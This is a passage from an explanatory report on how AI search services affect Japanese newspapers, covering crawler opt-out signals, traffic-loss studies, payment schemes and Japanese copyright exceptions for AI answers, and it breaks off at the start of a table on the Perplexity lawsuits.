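Perplexity argues that a crawler collects pages from across the web and stores them in case someone wants them, whereas its assistant fetches a particular page because a user has just asked something. On this view the assistant is more like a browser, and browsers have never consulted robots.txt. Perplexity says in its documentation that Perplexity-User generally ignores the file. For the same reason, OpenAI added a warning to its documentation in late 2025 that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Google also distinguishes crawlers from fetchers, which it describes as typically making a single request on behalf of a user, and its promise to obey robots.txt covers automatic crawls.

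The argument is reasonable when the user supplies the page. Someone who pastes in a link to the Aosawa Shimbun's article and asks for a summary has chosen that article and could have opened it in a browser. The argument is much weaker for the resident who asks which maternity wards are closing and has never heard of the article. In that case the service initiates the search, selects the article, copies it and writes an answer that makes a visit unnecessary, whereas a browser would at least have shown the newspaper's own page.

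Cloudflare's test falls between these cases because its questions were about particular sites. That partly excuses Perplexity for not obeying robots.txt, but a program that openly fetches pages for its users does not need to pose as Chrome.

A publisher can confidently use robots.txt to refuse only the crawlers that collect pages in advance. The more a service relies on fetching pages live, the less a robots.txt refusal covers, even when the company follows its own published rules.

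### The common signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each said they would support a single robots.txt signal for refusing AI training. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is implementing it too. It was Anthropic's Kevin Kelley who wrote the proposal, and Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, describes it as introducing no new commands and no new grammar. A publisher writes an ordinary group under a special name:

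```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This group refuses training on everything except the press kit. No crawler has the group's name, but each participating company reads the group as a statement of the publisher's wishes, so a newspaper no longer has to list every company's training crawler. Sasson (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that newspapers already blocking all crawlers with an asterisk rule still have to add the new group, because the general rule does not count as a training refusal under the new scheme.

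The signal doesn't cover search answers, because the draft defines AI training as using content to change a generative model's learned parameters, and retrieval doesn't change them. The signal doesn't restrict crawling either. If the Aosawa Shimbun adopted it and did nothing else, the paper would still appear in AI Overviews, ChatGPT's search answers and Perplexity.

Google's version goes slightly further. If a site refuses training through the common signal and has no explicit rule for Google-Extended, Google will treat Google-Extended as refused. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Google-Extended also covers grounding for Gemini, so the site's articles should drop out of the Gemini app's answers as well. A publisher therefore can't easily refuse training and stay in Gemini. Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode.

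Microsoft went further on the same day, with a separate control for grounding. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that publishers will be able to choose "training, grounding, or both while remaining eligible for Bing search results". The control works page by page, and a middle setting lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page but keeps it from outside companies that buy search data from Microsoft. Publishers that relied on Microsoft's older tags have to switch by 1 March 2027 or lose their existing refusal. The association has been asking for this separation since June 2025, but Bing has only a small share of the search market.

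Microsoft, Google and OpenAI did not yet honour the common signal when they announced it. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, Google aims to start some time in 2027, and OpenAI gave its timing as the coming months. Perplexity is not among the four companies. The draft also lets a company give its own controls priority over the signal and make different arrangements by contract.

#### Standards work at the IETF

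The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has not adopted the proposal. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that anyone can submit a draft of this type, and that people submit more than a thousand a year. Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, thinks formal status may matter little if the largest companies all support the signal and websites adopt it.

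The IETF's working group on AI preferences has been working on this for nearly two years. It has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses that a publisher can allow or refuse and one setting out how to state the choice. The second, *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), proposes a new line in robots.txt and a matching label that a server sends with each page. Unlike the robots.txt rule, which sits in a separate file, the label would accompany the article.

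Agreeing on definitions has taken longer. By November 2026, according to Cooper, the group had made progress on "AI training" and had mostly settled "search" after a more heated discussion. It was still arguing over a broader category that participants have called AI use, inference or grounding. Newspapers need that category because a line that allows search and refuses training would leave open whether an AI Overview counts as search, and Google already treats it as search.

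The distinction isn't hard to write down. Cloudflare published a signal of its own with three separate values: search, AI input and training. The Aosawa Shimbun could express its whole policy in one line:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

When Cloudflare launched its instruction for blocking Google's AI Overviews, Google had not said that it would follow it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews*. Google has also been inconsistent about what robots.txt is for. On 22 October 2026, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported on a Google video explaining that the standard covers crawling, not how anyone uses the content. But Google-Extended, a robots.txt rule about use, had already existed for three years, and eight days later Google promised to support another such rule. Cooper finds it notable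 that the October proposal has no equivalent signal for search, although two of its backers run almost the entire web search market and could have made one simple to declare.

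## What does AI search cost newspapers, and which services pay them?

AI search probably costs most Japanese newspapers little money today. In the best experiment so far, an AI Overview cut clicks to other websites by nearly 40 per cent when it appeared, but the average general newspaper in Japan earns only about 2.5 per cent of its income from digital business. Publishers have more reason to worry that they may fail to gain new subscribers, a loss that is much harder to measure. A few services have begun to pay for articles, though the sums reported for small publishers are tiny.

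### An industry that still lives on paper

The association's 104 newspapers had a combined circulation of 24.87 million copies in October 2025, down 6.6 per cent from a year earlier, according to *2025年の新聞界*, a review of the year by an association employee (阿部 [あべ], 2026). The fall was 0.3 percentage points smaller than the previous year's, so AI search has not visibly sped up the loss of print readers.

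The revenue of the 85 newspaper companies rose 0.2 per cent to 1.31 trillion yen in the 2024 financial year. It was their first increase in 13 years, but it came entirely from outside their traditional business.

| Source of income | Yen | Share of total | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sales | 633.7 billion | 48.3% | −3.0% |
| Advertising | 238.0 billion | 18.2% | −1.6% |
| Everything else | 439.2 billion | 33.5% | +6.4% |

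Digital business brought in an average of 2.48 per cent of revenue at 63 general newspapers, up 0.13 points. At three sports papers the average was 8.97 per cent. These are averages across companies, so they are a poor guide to an unusual company such as the Nikkei.

Advertising on newspapers' digital media fell by 6.2 per cent in 2024, to 19.5 billion yen, according to the advertising company Dentsu. AI search was probably not the main cause, because AI Overviews only reached Japan that August. 阿部 cites two other explanations, that advertisers moved money to video and that advertising prices fell.

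### What AI summaries do to clicks

The widely reported fall of 40 per cent comes from a field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The first version of the paper, from April 2026, put the fall at 38 per cent. PPC Land reports that Agarwal and Sen revised the paper on 17 June, and the figure is now 39.8 per cent. Both figures come from the same study.

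The two researchers recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that finds paid research volunteers. They all used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode. More than 95 per cent of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

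Google produced an AI Overview for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose Overview the extension had removed. With the Overview, 72 per cent of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54 per cent without it. On all other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups clicked at almost the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 times per search), which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

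Almost all of the drop in clicks came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. The top three ordinary results lost the most clicks. When the Overview appeared lower down, people clicked as often as they did without it.

The 40 per cent only applies to searches with an Overview, and a newspaper's total search traffic also includes the others. Using the figures from the first version, and assuming that Overviews don't affect other searches, the average number of clicks per search is

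$$0.42\times 0.38+0.58\times 0.63\approx 0.525$$

with Overviews and

$$0.42\times 0.61+0.58\times 0.63\approx 0.622$$

without them. That is a fall of about 16 per cent. It would grow if Google showed Overviews more often, even if each Overview did no more damage than before.

The experiment did not cover phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen, and its paid volunteers may search differently from other people. It measured clicks to all kinds of websites, and the first version does not separate news sites from the rest.

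*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) uses Pew Research Center data from a more representative group, 900 American adults who let the centre record their browsing in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their 68,879 different searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15 per cent for pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1 per cent of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an Overview (26 per cent of visits, compared with 16 per cent for pages without one).

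Google does not show Overviews at random, so this gap could partly reflect the kinds of questions that produce them. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce may not need to click on anything, with or without an Overview. Chapekis and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for the length and wording of each query and for each person's habits. In the baseline case, the odds of a click were still about half as high with an Overview ($e^{-0.68}\approx 0.51$). They rightly don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also collected the result pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some people may not have seen the Overview they recorded. But such errors would normally shrink a measured difference between two groups rather than create one.

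A much larger study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), measured how AI summaries affected visits to Wikipedia from search engines. Google turned on AI Overviews for users across the United States in May 2024 but did not make them standard in Germany or France until 2025. The study used this delay to compare visits to the same articles in different languages from December 2023 to December 2024. Visits to English articles fell by 5.45 per cent relative to about 500,000 German counterparts, and by 4.82 per cent relative to about 531,000 French ones. The study estimates the loss at roughly 100 million visits a month.

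The studies agree more closely than their figures of 5 and 40 per cent suggest. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole fall happened there, Americans made 12 to 14 per cent fewer visits from search, which is close to the 16 per cent above. The match is probably partly luck, because Overviews also reached other English-speaking readers during 2024, and Google showed Overviews less often then than in 2026.

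#### News sites

Traffic figures for news sites are worse, but the declines have many causes. *구글 AI 검색이 답을 주면, 언론은 무엇으로 사나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on how AI search affects the press, cites a Reuters Institute finding that visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites worldwide fell by 33 per cent in the year from November 2024, and by 38 per cent in the United States. It also cites a count in which 41 of the 50 largest American news sites had fewer visits in August 2026 than a year earlier, with *Newsweek* down 72 per cent.

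AI summaries can't explain all of the lost traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), a study of publishers' traffic, found that visits from search fell after May 2024, but so did direct visits, in which readers go straight to a news site. AI Overviews appear in search results, so they can't divert those readers. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, which could have shifted search traffic on its own.

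AI Mode may reduce clicks to websites more than AI Overviews do. In another randomised experiment that Lee describes, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University studied 1,100 American Google users and had some of them search only through AI Mode. That group's rate of clicking through to outside sites fell by 18.8 percentage points. Agarwal and Sen also saw far fewer clicks in their AI Mode group, but many people in it dropped out or installed other extensions to get the normal page back. Those who stayed may have been the ones who liked AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

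#### Little of this evidence concerns Japan

None of these studies measures how many visits AI search takes from Japanese newspapers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also compared English and Japanese Wikipedia, but they used the Japanese articles as a baseline for the English ones.

AI search probably reduces clicks to Japanese newspapers too, as it did in the American results, because people who already have the answer have less reason to click. The size of the effect may differ, since many Japanese people read news on Yahoo! Japan or LINE, and a newspaper there may get a smaller share of its readers from Google than an American one does. Japanese newspapers could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing monthly figures for visits from search and, for comparison, direct visits.

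### Google's reply

Google argues that AI Overviews lead people to search more and that the clicks websites still receive are of higher quality. In response to a lawsuit by American publishers, a Google spokesperson said that people "find Search more helpful and use it more" (Cousins, 2026, *Artificial intelligence*).

The claim about volume could be true even if every study above is right. A website's visits from search depend on two numbers:

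$$\text{visits}=\text{searches}\times\text{clicks per search}.$$

If clicks per search fall by 16 per cent, people would have to search about 18 per cent more for websites to get as many clicks as before. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between people with and without Overviews. This is only moderate evidence against Google, because people had used Google with Overviews for well over a year before the experiment, and two weeks may be too short for them to change how often they search.

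Google's claim about quality has less support. If an Overview satisfies people with only a passing interest, those who still click should be keener, so they should stay longer on the newspaper's site and be less likely to go straight back to Google. In an article about the revised paper, Agarwal and Sen report that they measured both and found no difference between the groups. Users with Overviews didn't rate their searches as better or easier either.

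Some past evidence supports Google. Traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News was unavailable in Spain, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan say most research on news aggregators has found that they help publishers. They also mention a study in which discussion on Reddit increased after Google introduced AI Overviews, perhaps because Google cites Reddit so often. So a website can gain if AI answers make it more visible. But an aggregator shows a headline, which gives readers a reason to click through to the story, and few newspapers are as prominent as Reddit. In the revised experiment, links inside Overviews accounted for only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

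Agarwal and Sen point out that an Overview reduces clicks to the results below it whether or not a particular publisher contributed to it. The opt-out that the association requested would give a newspaper control over its text, but it would bring back few readers as long as the Overview still appears.

### What the Aosawa Shimbun loses

Some arithmetic shows how much money may be at stake. Suppose the Aosawa Shimbun, the invented regional paper, has a yearly revenue *R*, of which a share *d* comes from digital business. A share *s* of the visits to its website comes from search, and AI summaries cut those visits by a fraction *f*. If digital income rises and falls with visits, the paper loses

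$$L=R\times d\times s\times f.$$

A newspaper with revenue of 10 billion yen and the average digital share of 2.48 per cent would have 248 million yen of digital income. If 40 per cent of its visits came from search, about 99 million yen of that income would depend on search visits. The 40 per cent is a guess, and readers can substitute their own figure.

| Fall in search visits | Basis | Yen lost per year | Share of revenue |
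|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | The experiment, averaged over all searches | 16 million | 0.16% |
| 33% | News sites worldwide, from all causes | 33 million | 0.33% |
| 40% | The experiment, if every search had an Overview | 40 million | 0.40% |
| 75% | A pessimistic forecast | 74 million | 0.74% |

The forecast in the last row comes from a Reuters Institute survey that Cousins cites, in which about one in five media leaders feared losing more than three-quarters of their search visits to AI within a few years. Lee reports that publishers overall expect a further fall of 43 per cent in three years. Publishers may well cut budgets because of these expectations, even though they are not evidence of what will happen.

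If newspaper sales bring in 48.3 per cent of the Aosawa Shimbun's revenue and fall by 3 per cent, as they did across the industry, the paper loses 145 million yen a year, about nine times the 16 million yen loss in the top row. Sixteen million yen might pay for two reporters, which matters in a small newsroom, but on these numbers the decline of print is a far bigger threat today.

The calculation probably overstates the direct loss, because some digital income doesn't depend on this month's visits. Monthly subscribers, for example, keep paying even if fewer people arrive from Google. But a web-only publisher with the same revenue and the same share of visits from search would lose 640 million yen in the top row, which may be why the strongest warnings have come from web-only publishers.

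#### The subscribers who never arrive

A Japanese newspaper's bigger worry is how to replace its print readers. Some people who arrive from a search come back, register, and eventually pay. If they never arrive, the newspaper loses those future paying readers, but the loss doesn't show in this year's accounts.

Suppose the Aosawa Shimbun would get 20 million visits a year from search but loses 16 per cent of them, or 3.2 million. Suppose one search visit in 10,000 leads to a digital subscription at 2,000 yen a month. The paper then gains 320 fewer subscribers a year, worth 7.7 million yen in annual fees. If subscribers typically stay for three years, the shortfall reaches 960 subscribers by the third year, or 23 million yen annually. This exceeds the direct loss in the top row of the table, although the two figures partly overlap because the table's digital income includes subscriptions.

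With one subscription per 1,000 visits instead, the same calculation gives 230 million yen a year, more than the loss from print's decline. So the argument about the future depends largely on a conversion rate that outsiders can't see. It also depends on which visits disappear. The resident who only wanted the names of two maternity wards was never likely to subscribe, but someone who follows the prefecture's hospital policy might, and may want more than a three-sentence answer anyway. If AI answers mostly replace quick lookups like the first, newspapers will lose fewer subscribers than the drop in visits suggests.

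The association's claim that AI search weakens newspapers' prospects is easier to defend than a claim that AI search caused their present troubles.

### Which services pay?

Several Japanese companies now offer AI services built on articles that publishers have agreed to supply. The services use the articles for different purposes, and few resemble AI Overviews.

The mobile operator KDDI planned to launch a news search in spring 2026 that would run on Google's Gemini model, according to Digital Watch's *Japan’s KDDI partners with Google for AI-driven news service*. The search would draw only on authorised articles, cite the original publishers and include about six Japanese media companies.

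KDDI's Buffmee, launched on 28 July 2026, answers questions from about 150 books, magazines and specialist websites, with the publishers' permission and with references, according to Telecompaper's *KDDI launches AI service based on licensed publishing and media content*. It covers subjects including cooking, parenting and finance, and doesn't search the wider internet. Compare the Cloud's *KDDI's Buffmee bets on vetted sources over broad retrieval* adds that it runs on Google Cloud and has a free version with limits on use. Neither description mentions newspapers, so Buffmee shows that a company can build an answer service with publishers' permission, but not yet that such a service can support news reporting.

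*AIに記事を｢タダ乗り｣させない､KDDIとソフトバンクが始めた出版社･新聞社へ対価を戻す新たな仕組み* (石井, 2026) presents SoftBank's scheme and Buffmee as ways to return money to publishers and newspapers. SoftBank opened a trial version, GaranAI, on 22 July 2026 and aims for a full launch in January 2027 or later. It supplies AI developers with data from newspapers and entertainment companies, and its contributors include Kyodo and the Sankei (ケータイ Watch, *ソフトバンクがAI学習向けデータ基盤「GaranAI」のベータ版を提供開始、共同通信や産経新聞などがデータ提供*, 2026). But GaranAI sells material for training, so a newspaper could earn money from it and still get nothing when an AI search service uses its latest articles.

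Kyodo had already made an agreement with another company in the SoftBank group, also for AI development. SB Intuitions (2024), which builds language models, announced an alliance and joint research with the agency that November. Kyodo's contract with Google for the Gemini app, by contrast, covers the use of its news in answers.

#### Paying by contribution

The clearest example of an AI service that pays Japanese newspapers for using their articles is ELNET AI, a product for businesses that ELNET and NTT Docomo Business launched in October 2026. It answers questions and helps write reports using licensed articles from 47 newspapers and one news agency, going back ten years. 久遠 (2026) reports in *ELNETとNTTドコモビジネス、新聞47紙を横断する生成AIを正式提供 記事貢献度に応じ収益還元* that the service analyses how much each article contributed to an answer and pays the newspapers accordingly.

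In its simplest form, such a scheme sets aside a sum *P* and gives publisher *i* a share in proportion to its measured contribution *c*:

$$p_i=P\times\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

If a month's fund were 1 million yen and the Aosawa Shimbun's articles made up 2 per cent of all contributions, the paper would get 20,000 yen. ELNET's formula may be more complicated. The two things to argue about are the size of the fund and how the company measures *c*.

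How much an article contributes to an AI answer is hard to measure. A company could count how often it cites each article, but a citation may support only a minor detail. It could instead remove an article and see how much the answer changes. But if two papers reported the maternity-ward closures, removing either one would leave the answer the same, and both would score zero. A newspaper would want to know the method before signing a deal.

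Note, a Japanese platform where anyone can publish articles, uses a simpler measure. It has a contract with major AI companies and is sharing their payments among writers according to how often AI services referred to their posts. It will make the first payments in mid-December 2026, for April to July, according to GameBusiness.jp's *note、AI「参照」対価をクリエイターへ還元* (2026). Ayohata (2026) points out in the newsletter *Publidia* that a writer who refuses AI training can still receive the money. Note therefore separates training from references to posts, as the association has been trying to get AI companies to do, and pays writers for the references, which are the use that matters for search.

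Some newspapers are also building their own services. The Nikkei has ASK! NIKKEI, which answers readers' questions as they read its articles. The Niigata Nippo has set up a generative AI company, which has made agreements with the Iwate Nippo, the Tokushima Shimbun and the Kitanippon Shimbun, 阿部 writes. These services keep readers with the newspaper, but only those who already go there.

#### Google's own payments

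One of Google's two payment pilots, News AI, pays publishers a fee to use their content in developing features such as article summaries and audio briefings. It has grown to more than 400 publishers worldwide, including CNN, the *Financial Times* and some local media, according to *グーグルのNews AIパイロット、提携パブリッシャーが400社超に拡大 地域メディアもライセンス対象へ* (久遠, 2026).

The American technology outlet The Information reported on the other pilot in September 2026, saying that Google was paying about 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. According to Lee's summary of the terms, Google pays for content that contributed meaningfully to an answer, and a link alone doesn't count. One early participant gets more than a million dollars a year, and a later one gets 50,000 to 60,000. Several small sites received less than 1,000 dollars over several months. For small and medium-sized sites,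 the payments reportedly came to less than 0.1 per cent of advertising income.

This would do very little for the Aosawa Shimbun. Even if all its digital income were advertising, 0.1 per cent of it would be 248,000 yen a year, against a direct loss of 16 million yen. Google hasn't published the formula, so a publisher can't check its payment. Turning the money down doesn't stop Google from using a publisher's articles, so the payment looks more like a gift than a fee for using them.

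Nobody knows what a fair price would be, and the JFTC has also been asking about article fees. The Yomiuri's demand for about 2.17 billion yen from Perplexity is for damages, so it isn't much of a guide to what a willing buyer would pay. Buyers can also use data-collection services instead of paying publishers. Ayohata reports that the company Miso tested ten of these services on 250 paid news sites in Britain and the European Union and got most of the article text from 96 per cent of the sites.

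Agarwal and Sen also worry that licensing could leave a newspaper dependent on Google for money as well as traffic. Payments might replace some advertising income, but they don't bring new subscribers or a direct relationship with readers. Large publishers are also more likely to get a contract. For the Aosawa Shimbun, a licence could therefore cover the losses in the table but not the larger, less certain loss.

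#### What SPUR can do

SPUR is meant to improve publishers' position in these negotiations. The BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Telegraph* and Sky News were among the organisations that launched it in February 2026. The association is only a supporting member, but in November the Asahi became the first Asian news organisation to join as a general member, which lets it help write the standards, according to Ayohata.

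SPUR is working on ways to measure AI use, including use without permission. A newspaper would be able to use these measurements to check a payment based on contribution. Without them, the Aosawa Shimbun has to accept whatever number the AI company reports. SPUR is also working on common licence terms, which could make it cheaper for a small paper to reach an agreement.

But SPUR doesn't negotiate licences or set prices for its members, who remain free to make their own deals. It may therefore help a newspaper prove that an AI company used its articles, but not help the newspaper get paid for them.

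## When does an AI answer built on news articles infringe copyright in Japan?

Whether an AI answer infringes a newspaper's copyright in Japan depends mainly on the answer's wording, even if the newspaper can prove that the service used its articles. The answer infringes if it repeats an article's creative phrasing, unless the repeated part is small and incidental or another exception applies. Passing on only the facts isn't infringement, even if the reporter worked hard to find them. The law is less clear about the copies a service makes before it answers, and much of the money at stake in the newspapers' suits against Perplexity may depend on those copies.

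### What copyright protects in a news story

Say the Aosawa Shimbun's story about the maternity wards opens like this, in translation:

> The prefecture will close the maternity wards at Aosawa City Hospital and Kitahama Hospital on 31 March. The midwives at Kitahama have stopped winding the clock above the delivery-room door. From April, women on this coast will have to cross a mountain pass to give birth.

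The Copyright Act protects creative expression of thoughts or feelings, but not bare facts, ideas, or wording that almost anyone would have chosen. Article 10(2) applies this to newspapers by excluding news items that only convey facts, such as short notices of deaths and staff transfers.

The first sentence of the story is close to that. Most reporters would write it much the same way, so the Aosawa Shimbun probably couldn't stop anyone from copying it. The other two sentences are different, because the reporter picked the clock out of everything in the hospital and found a particular way to describe the journey. The story as a whole is also a protected work. In 1994 the Tokyo District Court ruled for the Nikkei against Comline, a company that sold English summaries of its articles. The court reasoned that a reporter who works with facts still chooses which ones to include and how to order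 and phrase them.

To win an infringement case, a newspaper has to show that the AI service drew on its article and that the answer resembles it. The service's use of the article is usually easy to show with AI search, since the service often cites its source. Resemblance is harder to show because, under a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, a reworded text infringes only if a reader can directly perceive in it the essential features of the original's expression. Shared facts, ideas and commonplace phrases don't count.

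Copyright also covers only certain acts, including copying a work and transmitting it to the public, but not reading it. But a computer has to copy a text to process it, and *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024) explains that this can count as reproduction even if the copy never leaves the company. An AI search service therefore needs permission or a legal exception for its internal copies, whatever its answer contains.

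### The two exceptions

The Diet passed the two relevant exceptions together in 2018. In 2017, a government council had recommended that the law treat new uses of works according to how much they harm the copyright owner. Article 30-4 covers uses that normally do no harm, and Article 47-5 covers uses that do a little. This is why a publisher's refusal is relevant only under Article 47-5.

#### Article 30-4: copying without enjoyment

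Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work, as far as necessary, when the purpose is not for the user or anyone else to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings expressed in it. Enjoyment here means the intellectual or emotional satisfaction that people get from reading, watching or listening. Someone who photographs a painting to test a new camera isn't using it for enjoyment. The Article names data analysis as an example of a non-enjoyment purpose, and AI developers rely on that when they train models.

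A company can't satisfy the condition just by declaring a technical purpose. A court would also look at what the company did and how it came to do it. If even one of the company's purposes is enjoyment, the exception doesn't apply.

Otherwise the exception is very broad. Ueno points out that it doesn't restrict who may do the analysis or why, and doesn't require lawful access to the works.

The exception's main limit is a proviso that withdraws it where a use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". The standard example is copying a database for analysis without paying when its owner sells it for that purpose, because the owner loses a sale. According to 成原, if a newspaper sells its archive in a form ready for analysis, a company that copies the same articles from the newspaper's website may also fall under the proviso. But the company would have to copy enough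 to reproduce the database's creative selection or arrangement, so copying the maternity-ward story alone wouldn't qualify.

A court may treat a newspaper's robots.txt refusal as a sign that the newspaper plans to sell such a database, which would help it invoke the proviso. 成原 stresses that the refusal is one clue among several and doesn't by itself make the copying unlawful.

#### Article 47-5: small extracts in search results

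Article 47-5 covers services that search for information, or analyse data, and give people the results. These services may show parts of works that are already public if the use is incidental to the service and "minor". Whether a use is minor depends on what share of the work the service shows, how much text it shows, how precisely it displays the work, and similar factors. The Act sets no percentage or word limit. The article's second paragraph allows the copying needed to prepare such a service.

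An ordinary search result shows two lines of the article under the link, mainly to help the user decide whether to open it.

In its June 2025 statement, the association pointed to an enforcement rule under which the minor-use exception doesn't apply if the publisher has prohibited collection by means such as robots.txt. A service that ignores such a prohibition can't use the exception to show even a short extract without permission.

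The rule applies to collecting articles, though, and most of the newer controls only limit how they are used. The Aosawa Shimbun blocks PerplexityBot in its robots.txt file, so Perplexity should not be able to rely on Article 47-5. It allows Googlebot, so Google hasn't collected anything against its wishes. If the paper then turns off AI Overviews in Search Console, it is refusing one use of its articles while still letting Google collect them. That probably doesn't trigger the rule, though a court could disagree. An AI company might also argue that the rule was meant for ordinary search engines and doesn't cover services that rely on the data-analysis part of the Article.

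### What the 2024 General Understanding adds

The government's main interpretation of these Articles is *AIと著作権に関する考え方について* (March 2024), usually called the General Understanding in English. A subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs, adopted the paper after seven meetings and nearly 25,000 public comments. Copyright Agency's *Japan Copyright Office on AI and Copyright* (2024) describes the subcommittee's members as legal scholars, lawyers, judges and other experts.

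The General Understanding is not binding, as its opening page makes clear. Copyright law governs relations between private parties, so the courts decide what it means. The subcommittee wrote the document because there were hardly any rulings on generative AI and people wanted guidance in the meantime. A judge may find its reasoning persuasive, but whether a company followed it does not by itself settle whether the company infringed a newspaper's copyright.

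For RAG, the subcommittee said that whether Article 30-4 covers copying works into a database depends on the purpose. It doesn't cover copying meant to output all or part of the works' creative expression. In comments on the draft, the business federation 新経済連盟 (2024) quoted a footnote that contrasted this with RAG that is not meant to output such expression.

Even if Article 30-4 does not apply, Article 47-5 may allow the service to include some of the original text in its answer. The service generally needs the copyright owner's permission if the use is more than minor.

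Later guidance has mostly explained this position instead of changing it. On 31 July 2024 the Agency issued *AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*, a checklist of sensible precautions for each group involved with generative AI, including rights holders. Teaching material from AXIES, a Japanese association of universities for information technology, draws on an Agency presentation from that August and lists using works as RAG input to generate similar works among the acts that Article 30-4 does not cover.

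### Three answers to the same question

The resident asks an AI search service which maternity wards are closing. The service finds the Aosawa Shimbun's story and could use it in at least three ways.

#### Facts in new words

> The maternity wards at Aosawa City Hospital and Kitahama Hospital will close on 31 March. Women on the coast will then have to cross the mountains to give birth.

An AI answer built on news articles doesn't infringe copyright if it contains nothing that copyright protects. 成原 reaches the same conclusion even for an AI that produces such answers in bulk.

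The newspaper might try general tort law instead. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court awarded the Yomiuri about 238,000 yen against a company that had systematically copied its web headlines, even though the court didn't consider the headlines copyrighted works. But in 2011 the Supreme Court greatly narrowed this route, holding that using material outside copyright is a tort only if it harms some other legally protected interest. 成原 sees some room for such a claim where a publisher has spent labour and money gathering facts, but tort law still looks like a weak basis for a newspaper's whole business.

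If the service made its internal copy of the story only to extract facts, Article 30-4 should cover that copy, and the newspaper's robots.txt refusal makes little difference. But a service usually draws on the same stored copy for all its answers, so it may give one user this factual answer and the next a near-copy of the article. If the service meant to output the article's expression even some of the time, it had an enjoyment purpose when it made the copy. Article 30-4 then doesn't apply, and the copy could be unlawful even if this answer is harmless.

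A court would have to infer that purpose from how the service works. It might ask whether the company filters out long matches, what instructions it gives the model, and how often answers reproduce their sources. The General Understanding takes a similar approach to training. A few outputs that overlap with training texts don't show an enjoyment purpose, but "remarkably" frequent overlaps may help to show one. The subcommittee added "remarkably" after Ueno, one of its members, objected that the draft would make companies feel obliged to prevent all frequent overlaps.

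Some scholars reject this approach. Ueno cites Echi Yasuyuki among those who think that data analysis always counts as use without enjoyment, because the Article lists it as an example. That would greatly help AI companies if the court accepts that retrieval is data analysis. The subcommittee rejected this reading, partly because the Diet had written a separate rule, Article 47-5, for analysis that ends with showing people part of a work.

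#### A close paraphrase

> Both wards will close on 31 March. Midwives at Kitahama no longer wind the clock over the delivery-room door, and from April the coast's children must be born beyond a mountain pass.

Whether this answer infringes copyright is debatable. It copies no sentence from the article, so the newspaper would rely on its right to control adaptations, and a court would decide the case using the 2001 test.

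The service would argue that anyone may report that the midwives have stopped winding the clock, because it is a fact. The newspaper would reply that it is claiming only its choice to tell the end of the ward through the clock and then the image of children born beyond the pass, in that order and in nearly those words. I expect a lawyer on either side would admit that the newspaper has the better argument, but that argument would be weaker if the answer dropped one of the two images or mixed them with material from five other papers.

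The association has complained that many AI answers are of this type. In a 2024 statement quoted by 成原, it described long answers that contained the "essential features" of several source articles, the phrase the courts use. A newspaper would have to prove this separately for each answer.

#### Copied sentences

If the service reprints the second and third sentences of the story word for word, it is clearly copying and transmitting protected expression. Whether this infringes copyright depends on Article 47-5.

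Two sentences from a forty-sentence article might well be minor, and an ordinary search engine could show them under a link without much risk. It is harder to say whether they are incidental in an AI answer. 成原, drawing on work by the scholar Maeda, says the borrowed text must be subordinate to the results of the analysis. An answer that is mostly new but includes a short quotation could qualify, though 成原 expects such cases to be limited.

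Ueno is more open to the exception. He compares RAG with two services that officials and commentators had already placed under Article 47-5. One checks essays for plagiarism and displays the matching passages. The other recommends a medical treatment and shows extracts from the evidence. Both are good comparisons for an AI answer that reaches its own conclusion and quotes a line in support, but poor ones for the maternity-ward answer, which consists mostly of borrowed sentences.

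If the Aosawa Shimbun had refused the service's crawler, the enforcement rule should settle the matter in the newspaper's favour, whether or not the use was minor. The service could still try to rely on the separate exception for quotation, but an answer that blends in the newspaper's sentences without marking them would be unlikely to qualify.

### The suits against Perplexity

Three newspaper groups have raised these questions in two suits against Perplexity at the Tokyo District Court. Ota and Sasaki (2025), lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, set out the claims in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴*.

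| | Yomiuri | Asahi and Nikkei |
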